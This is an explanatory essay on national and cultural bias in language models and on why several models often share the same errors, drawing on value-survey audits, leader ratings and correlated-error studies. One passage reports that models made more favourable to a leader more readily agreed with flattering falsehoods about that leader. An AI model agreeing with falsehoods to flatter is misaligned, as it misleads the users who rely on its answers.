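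Zhao and colleagues did have a reference for their street scenes, a program trained on people's judgements of similar pictures. The models' scores matched the program's moderately well on beauty (rank correlations of about 0.6) and poorly on how boring a street looked (about 0.3). But the program reflects people's perceptions, so if people overestimate how dangerous a poor street is, a model that makes the same mistake will appear accurate. Detecting the shared error would require crime records for the same streets.

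### Can such bias be corrected?

Kerche and colleagues call bias "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI", because models learn from centuries of unequal writing about the world. They recommend remedies, such as reporting which places a model's sources cover and paying to digitise local archives, but expect these to reduce the harm, not eliminate it.

If the claim means that no model will ever be perfectly even-handed about places, it is probably true but hard to disprove, since any ranking of 197 countries will favour some of them. A stronger version would be that models will always lean towards rich, Western places. An audit of one OpenAI model can't establish that, and the lean towards the South that Trhlik and colleagues found in three other models is evidence against it. The uneven pattern of refusals in the original audit is also evidence against it if post-training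 caused the pattern, because developers would then have changed the answers to some questions without changing history. Kerche and colleagues could fairly reply that a refusal hides an association without removing it, and that a lean towards the South is still a bias.

A developer could test the stronger claim by retraining a model to correct the lean and repeating the 38,612 queries for "smarter" and for "safer". The correction would have worked if the model split or declined the comparisons of intelligence but still gave answers about safety that matched the crime figures, with no extra errors against poor countries. The developer would also have to check tasks outside the retraining, such as shortlisting job applicants from Chad and France with identical CVs. If the model still favored the French applicants, the retraining would have corrected only its answers to the audit questions.

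## Survey questions about values: the skew is not simply American

No statistic can settle whether abortion is justifiable or how proud people should be of their nationality, but surveys record how many people in each country hold each view. An auditor can give a model the same question with the same options and compare its answer with people's answers in each country. The model's answer can't be factually wrong, but it may be much closer to what Finns say than to what Jordanians say.

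Most of these audits use the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981. Its latest completed round, from 2017 to 2022, has 294 questions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that standardised surveys remain the best reference for comparing many countries, because everyday conversations and other traces of people's values lack the coverage and common format. However, an audit in 2026 compares a model with answers people gave four to nine years earlier, and opinions on immigration, for example, may have changed since.

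### From ten answers to a point on a map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions, such as how important God is in the respondent's life, whether most people can be trusted and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel base their well-known map of the world's cultures on answers to the same ten questions. A statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combinations of answers on which people differ most, and the first two become the map's axes. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

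Each country's average is a point on this map. Applying the same weights to a model's answers gives the model a point too, and its distance from a country is

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being" and averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction (they used only one for GPT-3). They then repeated the test for each of 107 countries and territories, telling the model that it was born and lived there.

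| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance to all countries | The same, when told the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The United States isn't among the three nearest countries that Tao and colleagues list for any of these models. They describe a lean towards English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. The Conversation later summarised this finding as strong alignment with American culture, a summary that leaves out most of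 those countries.

This test has a firmer reference point than most because the models were told to answer as an average human being. Few of the world's people live in countries like Finland, so a model whose answers place it there gives a poor estimate of the average human's answers. All five models erred towards self-expression. However, the map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model could land exactly on Finland's point and still answer many questions differently from Finns.

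### Canadian, compared with what?

In July 2026 Transformer Lab, a Toronto company that makes open-source software for building and testing AI models, published a comparison of five models with the World Values Survey. The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Opus, Grok, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. According to *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026), the team picked the ten questions on which Canadians and Americans differ most. Each model answered them as an American, as a Canadian and with no assigned identity.

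Overall, the models' answers were closer to Canadians' than to Americans', although the team had expected American answers. The lean was strongest on confidence in government, the effects of immigration and national pride. All the models were closer to Americans on the importance of religion and on whether most people can be trusted. Assigning the models a nationality usually moved their answers in the expected direction. When asked about government corruption, ChatGPT averaged 3.6 out of 10 as a Canadian and 6.9 as an American, a gap that McIntyre says closely matched the real difference between Canadians and Americans.

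These results are good evidence against the assumption that American companies' models simply reflect American opinions, but weak evidence that the models' opinions are Canadian. The comparison includes only two countries, so a model counts as Canadian on any question where its answer is closer to Canada's average than to the American one. If average national pride were 8 out of 10 in the United States, 7 in Canada and 5 in the Netherlands (invented figures), a model that answered 5 would count as Canadian even though its answer matched the Dutch average.

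Choosing questions on which two neighbouring countries disagree also leaves out the many on which they agree, where a model's answers might be far from both. At most eight of the ten questions can have favoured Canada, and a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses about once in 18 tries. Survey questions are also less independent than coin tosses, because people who think their government is corrupt tend to have little confidence in it.

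Claude's result needs separate treatment because Claude refused every question unless it was given a nationality to play, so its lean can come only from role-played answers. If it had played both nationalities perfectly, there would have been no lean. A lean therefore means that it played one nationality less faithfully than the other, not that it leans that way by default.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) has a similar limitation. It gave the World Values Survey and a morality questionnaire to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. A model with Finnish values would probably be closer to Americans in this study and closer to Canadians in Transformer Lab's, so both findings can be true of the same model, and neither identifies the country it most resembles. Ali Asaria, a co-founder of Transformer Lab, told McIntyre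 that the company may add countries such as Australia and New Zealand, which would help.

A model may not closely resemble any country. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave a Claude Sonnet model 55 items from the World Values Survey and found that its answers were distinct from those of even the nearest countries. *The Economist* placed recent models on the cultural map in July 2026. As the investor Tom Tunguz describes the magazine's chart, most of the models cluster in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from most countries' populations.

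### Why the models might lean this way

Asaria offers two explanations. The first is that a company that uses post-training to make its assistant polite, tolerant, trusting of institutions and wary of extremes will "end up accidentally building a Canadian". The second is that companies favour text reflecting the attitudes of wealthy, highly educated Westerners, and that Canada's population is more educated than America's. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) suggests a third, that the models reflect their developers' progressive views. This is hard to separate from the first, since developers have the most influence over a model's opinions during post-training.

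The two exceptions, religion and trust in strangers, are the most informative results. Educated people tend to be less religious and more trusting of strangers than their compatriots, and Canadians differ from Americans in the same way. If educated writers were the whole explanation, religion and trust should have been among the clearest Canadian results, but both went the other way. Training for politeness fits the results somewhat better. It predicts confidence in government, has little bearing on trust in strangers, and might even lead a model to call religion important to avoid giving offense.

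I would not put much weight on the religion result, however.

Models differ far more on the traditional–secular axis than on the self-expression axis, both in the older tests by Tao and colleagues and in *The Economist*'s. According to Tunguz, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, are at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis, while R1 is very similar to GPT-4o. Another set of five models might give different answers about God.

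Comparing a model before and after post-training would be a better test. Both versions of Llama and Qwen are often public, so researchers could ask both the same ten questions. If the Canadian lean appeared only after post-training, educated writers could hardly be the main cause.

### Asking in Dutch, or asking for a Dutch person's view

The language of the prompt had a large effect on which country's law a model applied in Wang and Suresh's audit, but it has less effect on values. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 survey items to ten models in eleven languages, with each language matched to one country or region. They compared prompts in the local language with prompts that asked for, say, a Dutch person's perspective, and ran every combination twelve times, for 332,640 responses.

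Naming a country's culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of its people than prompting in its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. With every type of prompt, the American, Chinese and French models all kept a bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Canada and Finland were not among the eleven countries studied, so the study doesn't show whether either would have been closer still. Most answers were fairly neutral, with progressive ones on some subjects, such as social tolerance.

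The language of a question may be a weak cue because so many countries share a language, and its effect also varies by subject. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested political answers in 16 languages on 14 topics and found that no language had a fixed lean. A gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. Translating the questions doesn't remove the Western lean. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a team led by the psychologist Mohammad Atari repeated its survey test in Spanish, with newer models, and got much the same results.

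Naming a culture in the prompt can move a model's answers further from that culture's. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o which nationality it was, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distance also rose for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Taiwan. Caricature is one possible reason. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, its answer was leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

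### Favouring the home side

A model's values are separate from which countries it favours, so a model with Dutch views on divorce might still take China's side in a border dispute. In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues had four models rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably and Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping unfavourably, except that DeepSeek rated Xi favourably.

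The four models all leaned towards certain Western leaders, and DeepSeek's bias towards its home country was a smaller effect on top of that. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, and higher in Chinese than in English, but it consistently rated Macron above Xi. France's Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the others did. Grok was very favourable to Zelenskyy, although Elon Musk, whose company built it, had criticised him. Making GPT or DeepSeek more favourable to a leader also made it more likely to agree with flattering falsehoods about that leader.

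Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven small open models before and after post-training to find the source of such national biases. The models read about an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had to pick the country that had acted more justifiably. They also had to pick the one that had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of choosing the first name would not be mistaken for a preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

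Six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would guess from their makers' location. The three Western ones moved against China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the pattern across companies is only suggestive. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Mistral favoured France when the prompt was in French but not in English. Its English score is a poor guide to what it would have written, though, because it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%.

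### Do survey answers predict anything else?

People rarely ask chatbots to rate the importance of religion from 1 to 4. Röttger and colleagues objected in 2024 that a model forced to pick from a fixed scale may give a different answer from the one it would write freely, and that rewording a question can change the answer too. If so, survey results may reflect the format and wording of the questions as much as the model. Tao and colleagues concede that although people's answers to such surveys correlate with their behavior, nobody can assume the same of a language model.

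When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was, without telling it to answer as a human, it sometimes chose 1 (very important) and sometimes 4 (not at all important). When it chose 4, it explained that an AI has no need of leisure. Averaging the two answers gives 2.5, a lukewarm view of leisure that the model never expressed. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also cite research in which, for some models, the option the model rated most probable differed from its written answer more than half the time. Bladon and Bent relied on such probabilities.

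Surveys have some support, since Moore and colleagues, also in 2024, found larger models fairly consistent across rewordings, translations and kinds of task, though less so on controversial topics, which are the ones that divide countries. Comparing models' answers with people's is also fair in that the people had to choose from fixed options too. But that doesn't show that a model that picks "tolerant" in a survey will give tolerant advice. Finding out requires testing the same value both ways, as Pourdavood did by turning his survey items into requests for advice, or studying real conversations, as Anthropic has done with Claude.

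### The right average without the minority

A model can match a country's average answer exactly and still misrepresent its people. Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In an invented country, 25% of people answer 1 and 75% answer 9, for an average of 7. Three models answer the question many times, each time as a citizen of that country.

| | Answers | Average | Standard deviation | Share answering 5 or below |
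|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 25% say 1, 75% say 9 | 7 | 3.5 | 25% |
| Model A | all say 7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 25% say 2, 75% say 10 | 8 | 3.5 | 25% |
| Model C | all say 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

Model A matches the country's average exactly, but it gives an answer that nobody in the country gave and leaves out the quarter of the population that rejects divorce. Model B's average is off by a point, but its answers preserve the disagreement. Model C always gives the most common answer, so its average is off and the disagreement is lost.

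The squared gap between a model's answer and a citizen's shows how much an average can hide. For a model that always answers m, in a country with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean squared gap is

(m − μ)² + σ²

The first term is zero for Model A and 4 for Model C, and the second is 12 for both. If we pair Model B's answers with citizens' answers from lowest to highest, every gap is one point, so the mean squared gap is 1. A map of national averages shows only the first term. ChatGPT's average of 6.9 for American views on corruption could therefore come from simulated Americans who disagree realistically or from simulated Americans who are all alike.

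Li, Li and Qiu (2025) found this loss of variety in practice in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people repeat. The researchers had GPT-4 and three Llama models answer two questions from a 2020 survey of American voters, on abortion and on unauthorised immigrants, as members of 395 groups defined by sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, more than 95% of the real members gave the same answer in 40% of the groups, while GPT-4's answers were that uniform in 80% of the groups. On immigration, real members were that uniform in 30% of the groups and GPT-4 in nearly all of them. The real difference is probably larger, because the survey had only about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, and a group with one member is always unanimous.

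A common way of scoring such simulations rewards this fault. The score is the chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member of the group, Σ pⱼqⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the group choosing option j and qⱼ is the model's probability of choosing it. As with guesses at a user's country, always giving the most common answer earns the highest score. On abortion, a model that reproduced every group's real split would score 44%, and one that always gave the most common answer would score 56%. GPT-4 scored 49%, higher than the accurate model, because it underrepresents people who give less common answers.

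Li and colleagues suggest that models lose variety because their training rewards accuracy in this sense. That explanation doesn't fit the first stage of training, in which a model does best by assigning each continuation its true probability. It better fits post-training, which also narrows answers in other tests.

They also propose restoring the variety by asking the model to answer as each of many narrowly defined groups, then weighting the answers by group size. On abortion, this made GPT-4's answers more varied. But its most common answer changed from allowing abortion as a personal choice, which half of the real respondents favoured, to allowing it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which 23% favoured.

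## Asking several models: why a second opinion can repeat the error

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about her father's will can ask two more chatbots the same question. If all three agree, she will probably stop doubting the answer. How much their agreement should reassure her depends on how often the three make the same mistake.

Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1. If they always err on the same questions, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one model alone.

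For the cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the correlation between the two models' errors, ρ, is 0.5, both models are wrong 12% of the time and both are right 72% of the time, so when they agree, the odds are 6 to 1 that they are right.

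### What an extra model is worth

Numerical answers can be averaged, which gives errors a chance to cancel. Let the errors of M models all have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two models. The variance of their sum is M variances of σ² plus M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With more models the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at ρσ². Independent models would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so M correlated models are worth

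M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is Kish's design effect again, with models in place of repeated answers.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 3 models are worth | 10 models are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These figures describe only how errors vary around their average. If the models also share a bias b, the mean squared error of their pooled answer is

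b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

and the first term doesn't contain M. Where the models have different biases, b is the average of them, so pooling reduces it only if some models err upwards and others downwards.

### Choosing the same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair had missed. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

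However, models can agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If unrelated models chose the three wrong options 75%, 20% and 5% of the time, their wrong answers would also match about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.20² + 0.05²). Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question that every model answered with D, although the key lists B. So the 60% doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. Whether or not they did, a user who takes agreement as confirmation is misled when the models choose the same tempting wrong option.

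More accurate models agreed more on their errors. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the other leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy. More accurate models may agree more partly because the questions they still miss have unusually tempting wrong options.

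Shared errors don't make good models worse as second opinions. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can both be wrong at most 10% of the time, even if they share every error, while two that are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong 9% of the time even if their errors were independent.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models.

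One study simulated a job market to see how models' shared errors affect people. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Any sensible group of firms would presumably have rejected some of these applicants as unsuited to the job, but the others lost the second chance that applying elsewhere is supposed to give.

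Wrong answers cluster in the same way on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

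The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average of about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too harsh for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Finding out that Gemini was best required having lawyers check the answers. There is no count of how often the popular wrong option was another country's rule, and some shared errors had more ordinary causes, such as questions about a document that the models never received.

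### Three forecasters and 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro how likely "Yes" was on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs.

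The models may have read some of the outcomes during training, because the questions were settled between 2019 and 2025 and the models answered in 2025, but this probably didn't produce the correlation between their errors. When Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain, the average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, compared with 0.77 on the full set. This filter misses outcomes that only one model had learned, but those would tend to lower the correlation, because that model's error would be close to zero and the others' would not.

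A more serious problem is that every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. If the event doesn't happen, nobody's error can be negative, and if it does, nobody's can be positive. Imagine two programs that pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, for events of which half happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between the programs' errors is

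0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

The programs share no knowledge or misconceptions, yet their errors are about as correlated as those of GPT-4o and Claude. On the 414 questions, the real models' average squared errors were between 0.21 and 0.25, close to the 0.25 that a program would score by always answering 50%.

By the formula, three models with a correlation of 0.78 are worth 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit as the number of models grows.) The 1.2 figure is a fair measure of how little accuracy a user gains by averaging the three, but a user can't tell from it whether the models were wrong for the same reasons or the events were simply hard to foresee.

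The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, because luck in the outcomes should largely average out over 568 questions. All three models overestimated the probability of "Yes", Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points, which is larger than Claude's alone.

A human second opinion may lean the same way. Before ChatGPT's release, the site's forecasters had overestimated the chance of "Yes" on technology questions by 25 points, the same as the three models' average. Across five topics, the human and model biases correlated at 0.87. This could be coincidence, given so few topics and only 16 technology questions, but models that learned from people's writing could well have picked up their misjudgements too.

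### Fifteen models guess too high

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models. They measured errors in powers of ten, so a guess of 10,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of +2. They then split each error into three parts:

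error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all the questions, c is the additional error it makes every time on one particular question, and u is the part that changes from one answer to the next. On any one question, μ + c is the bias and u is the noise. Averaging N answers from the same model gives a mean squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

where A is the variance of c across questions and B is the average variance of u. For the typical model, A made up 91% of A + B. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

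Pooling 15 different models did not reduce their overall bias. All 15 had a positive μ, meaning that they guessed too high on average, although for five of them the lean could have been chance. If the biases had been independent, with random signs, pooling would have reduced the bias by a factor of about √15, or 3.87. The actual factor was 1.00, so the pool was as biased as its average member. Any set of biases with the same sign gives a factor of 1.00, so this result shows that the models err in the same direction, but not that they err by similar amounts.

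That direction depends on the questions. Every model guessed too high on quantities below a million and too low on those above a billion. A test with enough large quantities could bring the average bias to zero while the models still erred in the same direction on nearly every question. This pull towards the middle explains only about 17% of A. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, different models' errors still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

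Discussion brought the answers closer together but barely improved them. When five copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of the answers fell by 93% in three rounds, while A fell by about 1%. Someone who saw only the final answers might mistake their near-unanimity for accuracy.

The largest of these models has 72 billion parameters, and none could reason at length before answering, so these effects may be larger or smaller in the strongest current models.

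### What four models get wrong about writing systems

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, from four companies in two countries. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 items, compared with about 5 expected if their errors were independent and the questions equally hard.

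In 137 of the 172, the models credited a script with a feature it lacks according to Fukui's database, and in the other 35 they missed one it has. Of the 137, 75 were about whether a script is used for religion. Fukui argues that Western writing about unfamiliar scripts dwells on their sacred uses, and that models therefore treat such scripts as religious by default.

The reference database is questionable on these points. It doesn't classify Mongolian and Manchu as religious scripts, but Fukui acknowledges that another expert might, since both appear in copies of Buddhist scripture. It also lists Arabic and hiragana as having no diacritics, although Arabic has optional vowel marks and hiragana uses small strokes to turn *ka* into *ga*. The models' answers on those items appear to be correct, even though they disagree with the database.

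Without the religion question, the models add a feature in 62 shared errors and miss one in 35, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. Fukui tests this against an even split and finds that chance is unlikely to explain it. But an even split is the right comparison only if half of the correct answers are "No". Most scripts don't have over 200 characters and don't run from right to left, so "No" may well be the more common answer. If 64% of the correct answers were "No", models that erred equally often on both kinds of item would produce the same ratio. The 172 items are good evidence that the four models fail on the same questions, but weaker evidence that they share a bias toward seeing foreign scripts as ancient and sacred.

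### The same zoo from eleven models

Models also share defaults on questions that have many correct answers. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?*, asked 11 models for examples of 297 kinds of geographic feature. All 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo, 10 named the Everglades for a wetland, and 8 mostly named Paris for a city. The places they named were mainly in the United States and elsewhere in the West.

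A second opinion can reveal such a default when the models' defaults differ. Someone who asks GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5 to name a country will probably get Brazil and then Japan, and can see that neither choice means much. But all 11 models give San Diego's when asked for a zoo, so a person who asks them all may conclude that it is the obvious one to visit.

### Why comparing models can't reveal a bias they share

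Write model i's answer as

xᵢ = truth + b + dᵢ + noise

where b is the bias common to all the models and dᵢ is the model's own departure from it. Subtracting another model's answer gives

xᵢ − xₖ = dᵢ − dₖ + noise

Subtracting one model's answer from another cancels the truth, so one can compare models without knowing it. But the subtraction also cancels b, the bias the models share, so no number of such comparisons can recover it. Measuring b requires subtracting an outside reference from the models' answers. Averaging the answers of many models then helps, because it reduces the noise in that measurement.

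Suppose the German daughter who is entitled to EUR 25,000 asks three models, and all three assume English law and tell her she is entitled to nothing. The models look perfectly reliable when compared with one another, but each answer is EUR 25,000 too low under the German Civil Code. Likewise, the agreement of all seven models in Wang and Suresh's audit doesn't show how many users got the wrong law.

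In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read mathematics tutoring conversations and classified what was going wrong for the pupil. Their agreement with one another was 0.17 to 0.19 higher on the kappa scale than that of two human raters who had not yet discussed their differences. Without the human labels, anyone would have judged the models more reliable than people. But measured against the labels the raters settled on, the models did worse than the raters, and their errors tended in the same direction. The raters' initial disagreement shows that the labels are partly a matter of judgement, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the models.

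Models can repeat each other's errors even in a larger panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On about half of those 51, they answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the 1,000 items.

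Some shared errors can be detected without a reference answer. Gorbett and colleagues present models with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell without knowing any arithmetic. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. The check catches the 6 pairs in which both models also accept the true claim. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look like correct ones.

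A wrong legal default would usually belong with those 4. A model that applies English law by default will answer yes when asked whether a parent can leave a child nothing, and no when asked whether the child is entitled to a fixed share of the estate. Its answers contradict each other only if it switches to another country's law between the two questions.

The reference answers need checking as well. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of their 529 questions because the models' answers were close to one another but far from the official answer. Four of these questions had a value that could be looked up, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. A reference can also hide errors if a model helped make it. Claude helped build Fukui's database, so if Claude introduced a mistake and all four models repeated it, the mistake would count as a correct answer.

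Even a sound reference may correct only the average. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to adjust the models' estimates for other questions. This removed the overall bias but left A almost unchanged. In the inheritance example, an even mix of English and German askers made the average answer EUR 12,500 too low. Adding EUR 12,500 to every answer brings the average error to zero but leaves every answer wrong, including those to the English askers, which had been right.

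### When a different model helps

A second model is most useful when models' wrong answers tend to differ. Two models that make unrelated slips in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so a match is strong evidence that both are right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this by having models choose among several candidate solutions. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, picking the answer that different models agreed on did as well as a perfect judge of the candidates could have. A model that scored its own candidates gained almost nothing. Agreement was less reliable on science questions, where models shared misconceptions, and on multiple-choice questions, where only a few wrong answers are possible.

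Disagreement between models is also useful because it shows the user that they need to look further. If two models give different dates for the same tax deadline, at least one date is wrong or the dates apply to different countries.

How different the second model has to be depends on how good it is. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation k times that of the better model, and neither model is biased. The plain average of the two beats the better model alone only if

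k² + 2ρk < 3

| Error correlation (ρ) | Fall in error variance if both are equally good | Largest k at which averaging still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.23 |
| 0.78 | 11% | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.05 |

When two models' errors have a correlation of 0.78 and the second model's errors are 15% larger, the average of their answers is less accurate than the first model's answer alone. This fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's results from 4,928 mixtures of models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model.

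Choosing a second model from another family may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict on a claim from its hidden states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula at the start of the section shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

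The effect of model family also varies between tests. Among 17 models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found practically no difference. Even the most varied sets of models still share wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected the 200 most diverse sets of five models. Models in these sets gave the same wrong answer less often than those in equally capable sets, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

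None of these studies varied the country that the training text describes, which would matter most for a national default. A Chinese company's model isn't different enough in that respect, since the Chinese-built models in Wang and Suresh's audit also applied US rules to most English prompts when they had to choose. Local training may not be enough either. A model trained on Taiwanese material also missed the Taiwanese inheritance question, though that is only one question.

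The daughter in Germany would probably get more help from adding a sentence that says where her father lived and died than from putting her original question to a second or third chatbot. In *CROSSLEX*, the strongest models made almost no errors on German law once the question named Germany.
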